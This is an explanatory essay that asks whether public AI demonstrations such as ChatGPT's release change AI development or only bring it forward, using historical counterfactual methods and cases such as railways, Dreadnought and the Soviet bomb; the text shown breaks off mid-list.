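# Do public demonstrations of AI capability change the course of AI development or only speed it up?

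## What would it mean for a demonstration to change the course of AI?

A public demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI) shows outsiders what an AI system can do, and commentators often trace a change in the whole field to one such event. ChatGPT is the best-known recent case. OpenAI released this question-answering program on the web at the end of November 2022, and by some estimates it had 100 million users two months later, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) counted it among the few products in a generation that bring a technology from engineers to the general public. Yet other companies could have released something similar. Google had offered consumers a limited version of its own chatbot, LaMDA, since August 2022 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

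Both readings accept the same facts but disagree about what would have happened in the following years if OpenAI had kept the program to itself. Nobody can observe that, so it helps to specify the kinds of difference a demonstration could make before asking which of them a given event made.

### What counts as a demonstration

Demonstrations differ mainly in who controls what outsiders see. In a staged test, the developer picks the task, the day and the audience. One example was Google's demo of Duplex, a program that phones restaurants to make reservations. The Philadelphia Inquirer recalls a consumer backlash because the program would not disclose that it was a bot. In a contest, the system faces opponents under rules that the developer does not write alone, as when IBM's Watson beat human players at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. A public release lets anyone try the system, so users soon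 find faults that a rehearsed test would have hidden. In a disclosed incident, which nobody plans as a demonstration, a system does something unexpected and an account of it becomes public. The case of LaMDA came close to this when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that he had come to believe the system was sentient, although few readers could check his impression for themselves.

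A capability may exist long before anyone shows it publicly. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive recalls that the model behind ChatGPT had been in the company's API, which lets programmers send requests to a model, for about ten months before ChatGPT's release. The gap could have been longer, because OpenAI decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and reversed course only in November, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025). Altman's launch message called it an "early demo". *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* ranked Google's LaMDA above ChatGPT, though outsiders had few means of testing that ranking because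 the public had so little access to LaMDA.

A demonstration changes what people believe about an AI system without changing the system itself. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what people thought language models could do and what they could actually do. He expected that gap to close eventually in any case. Any effect on AI development comes through the decisions people make in response, such as when an investor puts in money, a rival company moves staff to a new project, or a ministry drafts a rule. Treating the date of the demonstration as the date of the invention would distort any measurement of this effect, because a jump in attention would be mistaken for a jump in capability.

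### Some terms

Many of the systems in these arguments are language models, programs that write an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model through an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

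Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Anthropic says compute for the largest models was growing tenfold a year when some of its staff first plotted the figures, and it treats this growth as the main reason to expect further progress.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) notes that models have matched people on one benchmark after another, so researchers keep needing harder ones, and that specialists dispute how much the scores reveal about practical work. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then download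 and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Other developers keep the parameters private and offer only access to the model.

### Four possible outcomes

The course of AI development includes how fast capability grows, which methods are used, who leads and what rules apply. A demonstration may have no lasting effect on any of these. It may bring development forward, so that the same advances happen earlier but the pace afterwards is unchanged. It may speed development up, so that the pace rises and later advances come earlier by a growing margin. Or it may redirect development by causing a lasting change in methods, leading actors, openness or rules that would not otherwise have happened.

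The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes precisely between the two changes in timing in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's whole future as a curve whose height is the value of each moment. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left by a fixed amount of time. A "speed-up" compresses it horizontally, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100 and what would have taken 1,010 takes 1,000. Both operations also work on a curve of AI capability.

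Suppose a measure of capability stands at 100 on the day of a demonstration. Without the demonstration, it would grow by 15 points a year and reach 145 after 36 months. If the demonstration brings development forward by six months, capability reaches 145 after 30 months and every later level six months early. If it instead raises the pace to 20 points a year, capability reaches 145 after 27 months, nine months early, and the gain keeps growing. Capability then reaches 190 after 54 months instead of 72, a gain of 18 months.

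Let C(t) = 100 + 15t be capability after t years without the demonstration. If the demonstration brings progress forward by δ years, capability becomes C(t + δ), and every level is reached δ years sooner. If it speeds progress up by a factor γ, capability becomes C(γt), and the time gained at each level is a fixed share of the original wait, 1 − 1/γ. With γ = 20/15, that share is a quarter.

An early gain can also shrink. If capability starts six months ahead, at 107.5, but grows by only 12.5 points a year for three years before returning to its old pace, it reaches 145 after 36 months, the same time as it would have without the demonstration. The table compares this payback case with the others.

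| Capability level | Months, no demonstration | Months, brought forward | Months, sped up | Months, gain paid back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 12 | 6 | 9 | about 7 |
| 130 | 24 | 18 | 18 | about 22 |
| 145 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| 190 | 72 | 66 | 54 | 72 |

At 130, the columns for bringing forward and speeding up have the same value, so a single measurement at that point could not separate them. At 115, bringing forward even looks like the larger effect. An observer needs the slope of the line to tell them apart, and early on the slope can be misleading too. Ord's idealised shift happens at once, but he expects a real one to build up over a short period, during which capability grows faster than usual. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes the same pattern as a temporary burst of progress that leaves an enduring lead. For its first months, such a burst looks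 just like the start of a lasting rise in pace.

The word "speeding" can also mislead because, as Ord points out, someone who sets off a rise in pace that was bound to happen anyway has only brought it forward. In the example, suppose that without the demonstration, growth would have risen from 15 to 20 points a year twelve months later. The demonstration then adds five points during that year, or three months' progress at the new pace, and the lead stays at three months for good. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably a case of this, since farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, where scholars still debate whether it would have come by another route.

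Baily and colleagues' work on productivity helps show what could make a higher pace of AI development last. The light bulb raised output per hour while workplaces adopted it, but once nearly all of them had it, the extra growth stopped, at a permanently higher level of output. The electric dynamo led factories to reorganise and prompted further inventions, and the compound microscope made research itself more efficient. By analogy, a demonstration that only prompts rivals to release products they have already built is closer to the light bulb. To raise the pace for years, it would have to change something that feeds each new generation of systems, such as the yearly research budget or the number of researchers. Even then, parts of the field that didn't get more money may hold back the part that did. Forethought makes this point about progress in general, and in AI a laboratory with new funds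 may still have to wait for chips and power stations.

### When an early gain is paid back

A demonstration might speed up AI progress at first but slow it later. The argument for this depends on what AI researchers call an overhang, which is capability that developers could reach quickly with existing means but have not yet reached. According to this argument, if a demonstration prompts developers to use up the overhang now, less of it is left for later, so later progress is slower and society gets more time with intermediate systems.

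A contributor to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, accepts this only under narrow conditions. Someone must be almost certain to close the overhang eventually, and closing it early must not affect what follows. It can't lead people impressed by the demonstration to spend more, or produce new insights by giving people longer to work with the better systems. Closing the overhang must also not be enough by itself to reach human-level AI. As an extreme example, the contributor imagines a button that instantly performs half of all the remaining research and then halts work for exactly the time saved.

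Real demonstrations seldom come close to meeting these conditions, because they are often meant to impress people who control money. It therefore seems unlikely that slower progress later would fully offset the speed-up from a celebrated demonstration. A partial offset is more plausible, and its size depends on what limits progress. If the limit is the price of computing, an early product may barely change when later ones arrive, but if the limit is new ideas, proof that a method works can bring forward everything that builds on it.

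### Redirection

We can't detect a change in direction from this arithmetic. Capability could reach 145 after 36 months in two different worlds. In one, three companies hold the most capable models behind a paid service, and a regulator inspects each model before release. In the other, anyone can download an open-weight model of the same strength, and no such regulator exists. The graph would show the same line for both worlds, even though their trajectories are very different. Ord mentions another way of drawing the future that would show the difference, as a path through a space with many dimensions, and remarks that two histories might follow the same path at different speeds. In these terms, a demonstration can change the path, the speed, or both.

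An argument between Christiano and a critic about ChatGPT concerned both the speed of AI development and its course. Asked in effect how much later human-level AI would have arrived if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These are rough guesses, and Christiano said he had not thought about his for long. The critic worried more that the release had drawn more companies into the field, and that regulation would be harder to achieve with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that burdened their smaller competitors. This part of the dispute is about whether the release changed AI's course, which an estimate in weeks cannot measure. Settling it would require looking at who builds the systems and what the law requires of them.

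### Publishing, withholding, staging

A laboratory with a new capability can publish it, keep it secret, or demonstrate it to a chosen audience, and the best choice depends on which outcome it expects. If a rival will demonstrate the same capability in three months, staying silent delays the public reaction by three months at most, and the rival gains the customers and the first chance to shape how people understand the technology. If no rival is close and a demonstration would raise spending for years, publishing could do far more harm than the first few months suggest. If the demonstration would mainly affect law or openness, the laboratory needs to consider how officials and competitors are likely to respond.

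Anthropic says it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to advance the rate of progress, and that it is careful about demonstrations even when it publishes nothing. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By this reasoning, a release does little harm if outsiders have already seen something nearly as good. That is reasonable, but a company with a product to sell has an interest in judging the gap to be small. Google was cautious for another reason. A former product manager for LaMDA told TheWrap that the company thought hard about damage to its reputation.

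Withholding demonstrations can also harm safety. Anthropic argues that if future models prove very dangerous, somebody must produce compelling evidence of it, which will probably require work on large models. Forethought shows that moving all progress ahead by a year benefits humanity if an outside event, such as the death of the sun, will end it on a fixed date, but harms humanity if a technology that also arrives sooner will end it. Forethought distinguishes this from differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. A laboratory could, without contradicting itself, support a demonstration that leads governments to fund safety research and oppose one that leads investors to fund larger training runs, even if both sped up the next model equally.

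## How do historians tell a decisive event from a change already under way?

Historians who call an event decisive are claiming that later developments would have gone differently without it. This claim is a counterfactual, a conditional statement whose "if" clause is false. A laboratory makes a similar guess about what others would do without it when it keeps a result secret because it sees no close rival. Historians can't observe what would have happened without the event, but they can collect evidence about it. They can find out who else was about to do the same thing (the runner-up test), which decisions people had already made (the prior-plans test), whether some measured quantity changed course afterwards (the trend-break test), and whether the change lasted (the persistence test).

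### Counterfactual reasoning

"If nobody had built railways, the American economy would have been smaller" is a counterfactual. Schatzberg (2014) points out in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* that historians cannot avoid such statements, because anyone who says that event A caused event B implies that B would not have happened without A. He thinks less of "what if" stories told for their own sake, which he regards as historical fiction.

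Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's collection *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) set out criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. One is to change as little of the past as possible. In Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, a first assassin missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and Gavrilo Princip got his chance only because the archduke's cars took a wrong turn and stopped in front of him. A historian asking whether the First World War depended on the murder need only imagine that the cars kept to the planned route. Imagining a Europe without nationalism would mean changing a century of history, which would leave little of the Europe of 1914 to compare with.

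The rest of the imagined world must also stay consistent with the change. If Richard Nixon had won the close election of 1960, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president might also have sent enough troops to make the Bay of Pigs invasion succeed in April 1961, and then there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

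Then the historian traces the consequences, including any that would return history to its old course. If the Spanish Armada had landed an army in 1588, Spain might well have conquered England, but Philip II's successor was far less capable and might soon have lost it again. A chain of consequences also quickly becomes less probable as it gets longer. If each of five steps has an even chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent.

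People tend to underestimate how easily past events could have gone differently. Tetlock and a colleague asked foreign-policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group saw only the question, a second also saw three points at which events could have turned, and a third also saw arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more the experts were shown, the less inevitable the crisis looked to them. This suggests that hindsight hides real alternatives. But the history was the same for all three groups, so a vivid description can also make an alternative seem more likely.

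One safeguard is to use alternatives that people tried, so that the historian only has to extend something that happened on a small scale. Schatzberg did this in his work on aircraft. Metal became standard for high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s, and wood almost disappeared from new designs. A few dissenters kept working on wood with new synthetic glues, and by 1937 they had prototypes in moulded plywood. When aluminium ran short at the start of the Second World War, all the major combatants built wooden aircraft, including Britain's very successful de Havilland Mosquito. Schatzberg therefore argues that manufacturers could have used wood much more widely, and that they preferred metal partly because it stood for progress.

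### What would America have lost without railways?

Some historians have tried to quantify counterfactuals. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Joel Mokyr (2001) calls Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) the most famous counterfactual based on the economics of prices. Many earlier writers had treated railways as indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by the next best means, using boats on rivers, lakes and canals, and wagons for the rest of the journey. He called this extra cost the "social saving" of the railways.

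Fogel estimated that trains saved about $73 million, or 0.6 per cent of the country's gross national product, on farm products travelling from the Midwest to the East and South. Boats often charged less than trains, so most of the saving came from other costs. Without trains, goods would have needed more wagon haulage and more loading and unloading, and merchants would have had to hold larger stocks while the canals were frozen. The saving rose to roughly 2 to 3 per cent of national product when Fogel added shorter journeys from farms to local markets. That figure depended on how far Americans would have extended their canals and improved their roads, and he sketched about 5,000 miles of extra canal they could have dug. His method gave a saving of less than 5 per cent when extended to all freight.

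An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year makes up a loss of 3 per cent in about nine months. On these figures, moving farm freight by rail let the economy reach its 1890 income less than a year sooner.

Critics, including the economist Paul David, objected mainly that Fogel removed the railways from the economy of 1890 but left everything else unchanged. Railways had influenced where people settled, how large factories grew and which industries existed. A country that had never had railways would have had different goods to ship, and perhaps far fewer. Fogel argued that holding the quantity of goods shipped fixed exaggerates the loss, because people facing more expensive transport would have moved production or bought closer to home. His argument holds if unit production costs are the same at any scale, but it may fail if cheap transport made large factories possible and those factories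 made goods cheaper.

The claim that growth was impossible without railways still fails, but the dispute limits what Fogel's figure can show. He estimated what the country would lose if its railways vanished in 1890, rather than how sixty years without railways would have affected it. Both questions require a comparison with the next best means of transport. A demonstration's effect must likewise be measured against what would have taken its place, since something usually would have.

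### The runner-up test

To apply the runner-up test, a historian asks how soon someone else would have done or shown the same thing. The idea comes from the study of simultaneous discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace arrived separately at natural selection.

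The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, so the ones that need a special explanation are those made only once (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He noted that others repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries without knowing that Cavendish had made them. Merton (1963) also observed that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly drawn attention to multiple discovery, which suggests that the idea is itself a multiple.

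If the runner-up worked independently, the gap between the two dates is an estimate of how much time the first person saved everyone else. Examples, mostly from the 1922 list, show how widely that gap varies.

| Discovery | First | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell, 1876 | Gray, 1876 | hours between filings |
| Liquid oxygen | Cailletet or Pictet, 1877 | the other, 1877 | under a month |
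| Ether in surgery | Long, 1842 | Morton, 1846 | 4 years |
| Laryngoscope | Babington, 1829 | Liston, 1837 | 8 years |
| Laws of heredity | Mendel, 1865 | De Vries and two others, 1900 | 35 years |

A long gap between a discovery and its runner-up can make the first discovery look more decisive than it was. Biologists took little notice of Mendel's work before 1900, so without it they would probably have learned the laws of heredity at about the same time. Similarly, Crawford Long operated on a patient under ether in Georgia in 1842, but surgery began to change only after the dentist William Morton publicised the technique in 1846. For a public demonstration, the relevant runner-up is therefore the next person who would have shown the result to the same audience.

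When no runner-up is recorded, a historian can only estimate the odds that someone else would soon have succeeded. If three rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But if all three are waiting for the same component, they will probably succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is not much higher than 30 per cent.

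Lists of multiples are also a biased sample. Compilers work from histories of science and old priority disputes, which cover only things that somebody eventually found. The lists therefore leave out inventions that people could have made centuries ago but never did, which makes invention look more inevitable than it is. There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so many discoveries that a second person was close to making look as if only one person could have made them. For both reasons, we can't use a count of the entries to estimate what share of all inventions was bound to happen.

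Two inventions with the same name may differ in important ways. Kant and Laplace both appear on the 1922 list for the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but Laplace's account was more detailed. Bell and Gray filed hours apart, so the telephone would have been delayed very little without Bell, yet the patent gave Bell's side control of it. When the runner-up is close behind but is a different company with different plans, an event may have redirected development while barely changing its timing.

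### The prior-plans test

In the prior-plans test, a historian takes a decision that people credit to an event and looks for institutional drafts, budgets, contracts and minutes dated before the event. If a ministry signed the contracts in March, an event in June cannot have caused them. More often, the records contain an earlier proposal that nobody had adopted, and the historian then needs to explain why old proposals pass when they do.

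In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described American policymaking as three largely separate streams. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and public moods change what is politically possible. Now and then the three come together and open a policy window, a short period in which officials can adopt an existing proposal. Its advocates have often waited years for a problem to attach it to.

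Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies "focusing events", one of the things that open such windows. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example. Bills on liability for oil spills had stalled in Congress for more than a decade before the wreck, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

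Most of the law's main ideas were older than the spill, but the bills had failed repeatedly and might have kept failing without a disaster. Someone who applied the prior-plans test carelessly would find the old drafts and conclude that the spill made no difference. It helps to know how far a plan had got and how often similar plans fail. A draft by one official is weak evidence that something would have happened anyway, an approved budget is much stronger evidence, and a half-built factory is stronger still. If nine in ten comparable bills fail in committee, an existing draft would probably have failed too.

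A policy window can affect which policy is adopted as well as when, because officials tend to choose whatever proposal is ready. If another group had had a finished proposal in 1989, the same spill might have led to a different law. Advocates know this, so after a shock they present old plans as answers to it. Some American supporters of federal education spending did this after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The stated reason for a policy is therefore poor evidence of where the policy came from.

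Dated documents can show that a plan existed before an event, but they are less reliable on why somebody finally approved it. Leaders often keep quiet about their motives or give different people different accounts. Nikita Khrushchev told various officials whatever he thought would win their support for putting missiles in Cuba, and historians who searched archives in four countries still found no firm evidence of his reasons.

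### The trend-break test

Where there are regular measurements, a historian can project the old trend past the event and compare it with what followed. A simple version fits this equation:

y(t) = a + bt + cE(t) + d(t − T)E(t)

Here y is the measured quantity, t is time, T is the date of the event, and E(t) is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The series starts at level a and rises by b each year before the event. The number c is any sudden jump at the event, and d is any change in the yearly rise. In the example where capability rises by 15 points a year, a sudden gain of six months' progress gives c = 7.5 and d = 0, and an increase to 20 points a year gives c = 0 and d = 5.

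The historian Jay Winter used a similar comparison to study British losses in the First World War. He used life-insurance records from the decade before the war to work out what death rates would have been in peacetime, for each war year and five-year age group. He then subtracted these from the actual death rates to estimate the war's toll. The method suits a very large cause that acts quickly on a quantity that had been changing smoothly.

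The last year of the war also shows how the test can fail. An influenza pandemic killed people in Britain in 1918, so a rise in deaths that year could have come from either the war or the influenza. Historians can't separate the two using British figures alone, but they might be able to by comparing them with figures from a neutral country that had the influenza but not the war. Suppose deaths per thousand rose by 5 in the neutral country and by 12 in Britain. The war would then account for 7 of the 12, provided the influenza was equally deadly in both places. This method requires a place that the event did not reach, and there may be no such place for an AI demonstration that the whole world saw on the same day.

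Smaller problems can also produce a false break or hide a real one. A jump of 7.5 points means little if the series often moves by 10 points for no known reason. Someone who finds the sharpest bend in a series and then searches the newspapers for a nearby event will usually find one. A count of inventions per year rises steeply towards the present partly because recent records are fuller. Choosing the date and the measure before looking at the data guards against the worst of these problems, but it can't rule out another cause that acted at the same time.

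### The persistence test

Some changes fade when public attention does, so a historian applying the persistence test asks whether new spending, rules or methods outlasted that attention, and what kept them in place.

One possible answer is path dependence, an idea that the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur did much to develop. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses David's definition, under which a process is path-dependent if it is not guaranteed to end in a single stable outcome whatever happened earlier. David's best-known example, from 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because machines had it, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep building it. Arthur analysed how this kind of feedback can turn a small early lead into dominance.

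A game with an urn shows why early accidents have more effect than later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any level between 0 and 100 per cent. A red first draw raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 67 per cent, while a red draw when the urn already holds fifty of each colour raises it only to about 50.5 per cent. By the same logic, a demonstration is more likely to fix the direction of a field when the field is new and people have not yet invested in one method.

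Mokyr cites radio as a case where the outcome was not yet settled. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways to transmit continuous waves: the oscillating arc, the radio-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. The tube won, but Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why the industry could not have built on one of the others. Economists such as Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that accidents often decide such contests. They argue that the better product usually wins in the market and that people keep using it because it is better.

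That objection exposes a weakness in the persistence test. A change may last because an event made it hard to reverse, or because it would have happened in every plausible history, even without the event. Persistence can show that a change was more than passing excitement, but a historian needs one of the other tests to show that the event caused it.

Thomas Hughes described another source of lasting change in his history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983). Investors and politicians can easily shape a young system of generators and wires. As the system grows, it acquires trained staff, expensive equipment, customers and favorable laws, which make it harder to redirect. Hughes called this technological momentum.

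*The Value of Counterfactual Analysis* (Vinsel, 2014) describes a similar effect from the Eads Bridge at St Louis, an example it takes from the historian Jack Brown. By 1888 an average of 1,390 railway cars crossed the bridge every day. The rival design that its promoters had defeated had a single track and could never have carried so many. But Brown doubts that St Louis would have had so much traffic if the smaller bridge had been its only crossing. The city had grown around the bridge it got. Vinsel also relates the architecture critic Reyner Banham's observation that the freeways of Los Angeles duplicate its old railway lines, so the layout outlasted the railways that produced it.

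Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for the moment when a lasting path begins. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a period, short relative to how long its result lasts, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. A juncture of two years might precede a path of fifty. In their account, a critical juncture need not end in change, because people may have a real chance to choose a new course and then restore the old one. Historians who look only at events followed by change will overlook these cases and overestimate how often dramatic events are decisive.

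### How inevitable is technology?

Merton's view leaves little room for any single event to matter. If all discoveries are multiples in principle, removing an inventor or a demonstration changes only who makes the discovery and when. Many historians of technology resist technological determinism, a broader idea that often goes with this view. Barbara Hahn, writing for the American Historical Association (2014), describes it as the belief that tools and inventions, rather than humans, drive change, and says that most research in her field undermines it. Historians now study failed devices alongside successful ones, and ask for whom a device worked better and why those people had more influence. For instance, the bicycle with one huge wheel lost to the modern design, although some daring riders preferred it.

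This critique convincingly explains why one design beats another. It is less convincing against the claim that some design of the kind would have appeared, because people who want a bicycle for different reasons still all want one. Bouterse's distinction between determinism and inevitability helps explain why. In a deterministic world, earlier conditions fix every event, but slightly different conditions might lead to a very different result. Bouterse calls an outcome inevitable when most of the histories that were possible at the time lead to it. The question about a demonstration is therefore whether AI development would eventually have reached much the same point if the demonstration had come later or from someone else.

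Mokyr thinks that technology is much more contingent than lists of multiples suggest. He asks whether the necessary knowledge had to arise, whether anyone had to turn it into a working technique, and whether people had to adopt that technique. Multiples bear mainly on the second of these, since rival inventors usually start from the same knowledge. If T is the technique and K the knowledge behind it, the chance of getting the technique is:

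P(T) = P(T given K) × P(K) + P(T without K) × P(not K)

Suppose a piece of knowledge has a 20 per cent chance of arising, and that inventors find a technique 90 per cent of the time if they have the knowledge and 5 per cent of the time if they don't. At the outset, the chance that they find the technique is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22. Someone looking only at inventors who had the knowledge would see several of them succeed at once and think the technique inevitable.

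An outcome also looks less likely from further back in time. Mokyr calculates that if each of ten successive steps has a 95 per cent chance, the whole sequence has only a 60 per cent chance. Otto's internal combustion engine of 1876 looks likely given the physics of the mid-nineteenth century, but much less likely given what Roger Bacon knew in the thirteenth.

When several people introduce an invention at about the same time, this can show that each of them was replaceable, but not that the invention had to arrive when it did. Anaesthesia is an example. Chemists first made ether in 1540, Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and an anonymous note of 1818 mentioned the effect of ether. Yet surgeons kept operating on conscious patients until the 1840s, when several people in quick succession introduced ether, nitrous oxide and chloroform. Ether in surgery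 is on the 1922 list, and by the runner-up test no single pioneer made much difference. But Mokyr argues that the discovery could have come a century earlier, since nobody in the 1840s understood how the substances worked either.

Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between these two. He considers path dependence strong because new technologies combine older ones in an enormous number of possible ways, inventors have explored these possibilities haphazardly, and an early leader tends to attract more work. But only a small fraction of possible technologies may be useful, different routes may lead to the same regularities of nature, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major types will tend to appear eventually. His claim about the major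 types is harder to check than his claim about policy, because we have only one fully industrialised world to study.

Much of the disagreement depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Mokyr himself says that if we replayed the history of techniques with the same underlying knowledge, the result would differ in detail but not in essence. Fast long-distance signalling, for example, existed before the electric telegraph. Claude Chappe's network of towers with movable arms could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes under good conditions, while a rider took two days, and at their peak such towers covered 5,000 miles. An electric telegraph of some kind was likely once Alessandro Volta had invented the battery, and inventors had proposed chemical versions as early as 1795. An electromagnetic telegraph also required Hans Oersted's discovery, around 1820, that a current moves a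 compass needle. Many more things had to happen for Samuel Morse to build one in the United States, with his code and his backers.

Adding detail to an event's description can only lower its probability, because every history that contains Morse's telegraph also contains an electric telegraph, but not the other way round. Who counts as a runner-up also depends on the description. In Britain, William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone had an electric telegraph in 1837, the same year the 1922 list gives for Morse's. They were close runners-up if the event is the arrival of the electric telegraph. If the event is Morse's code becoming the common language of telegraph operators, their success is very weak evidence of what would have happened without him.

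## What did the Dreadnought, the atomic bomb and Sputnik change?

Like Morse's telegraph, HMS Dreadnought had close competitors or none, depending on how it is described. Japan started building a battleship designed around a single size of heavy gun before Britain did, but Britain finished one first, in 1906. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 also came after years of work in more than one country. After each of the three events, rival governments started or enlarged major programmes, and the records show fairly well how much of this they had already planned.

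### HMS Dreadnought

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and some smaller ones. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, and steam turbines made it faster than ships with piston engines. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* explains that smaller guns could make it harder to hit targets with the big ones. It dates Japanese and American thinking about "all big gun" ships to 1904. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the head of British warship design also considered arming an earlier class this way that year, but chose mixed guns.

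Japan laid down Satsuma in May 1905, designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns. The United States ordered two South Carolina-class ships, with eight 12-inch guns each, in March 1906, according to Naval Gazing. Britain had launched Dreadnought a month earlier, so the date of the American order doesn't show by itself that the design was independent. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *South Carolina Sisters* traces that design to ideas from well before the British ship.

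None of these rivals would have had an all-big-gun ship at sea in 1906. Japan ran short of 12-inch barrels, so it completed Satsuma with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns. The Americans laid down South Carolina only in December 1906, at about the time Dreadnought entered service, and commissioned it and its sister ship in 1910. Britain therefore finished such a ship about three years before its rivals, although it had the idea only slightly earlier.

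Germany began challenging the Royal Navy before Dreadnought was built. According to Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, it started a serious building programme in 1898 and doubled it in 1900. Germany launched its first ship of the new type, Nassau, in 1908. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) credits the British ship with changing the nature of the Anglo-German race, and reports that by 1914 all major navies measured their strength in dreadnoughts and the related battlecruisers. To show that Dreadnought also made Germany build more, a historian would have to compare Germany's later fleet with the one the 1900 programme would have produced anyway.

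Historians disagree about whether Britain made a mistake by building Dreadnought. Some blame Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, for wiping out Britain's lead in older battleships. If Britain had 40 of these and a rival had 20, its lead of 20 ships would shrink to however many dreadnoughts it could finish first once only the new type counted. 1914-1918-online also reports the opposing view, that Fisher got ahead of navies that were already planning such ships. Britain built Dreadnought in about a year, partly to show that it could outbuild any challenger.

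Because of the Japanese and American designs, Britain's older ships would have lost much of their value within a few years whatever Fisher did, which supports his defenders. His critics can still reply that Britain could outbuild everyone, so it could have waited for a rival to finish such a ship first. On either view, Dreadnought made a new type of ship arrive sooner and gave Britain a head start in an existing rivalry.

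### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

Several governments were considering an atomic bomb before Hiroshima. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes four governments' wartime decisions. The United States and Britain chose to build a bomb, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany essentially chose not to go ahead. By 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of material.

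Soviet leaders also had good secret information, but they were slow to use it. In October 1941 a spy's copy of a British report reached Moscow. In it, British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, and could be ready in two or three years. The German army was then advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

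The following April, the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a nuclear research programme. He had noticed that American journals no longer printed new papers on nuclear physics and had correctly guessed why, according to The New York Review of Books. On 28 September 1942, Stalin approved a study of whether a bomb was possible. The project remained small, with about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945 by Holloway's estimate. That May, Beria and the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked for 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory.

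Stalin wanted faster work even before Hiroshima. When Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, he showed little interest, but he privately told his advisers to hurry the project, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The larger change came on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing. In an edict signed by Stalin, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) ordered four main things:

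- A Special Committee of nine people, with Beria as chairman, would supervise all work on atomic energy, including the production of a bomb.
- A new body, the First Main Directorate, would manage the laboratories and factories, with its own category in the national budget. Outsiders could not even ask about its work without special permission.
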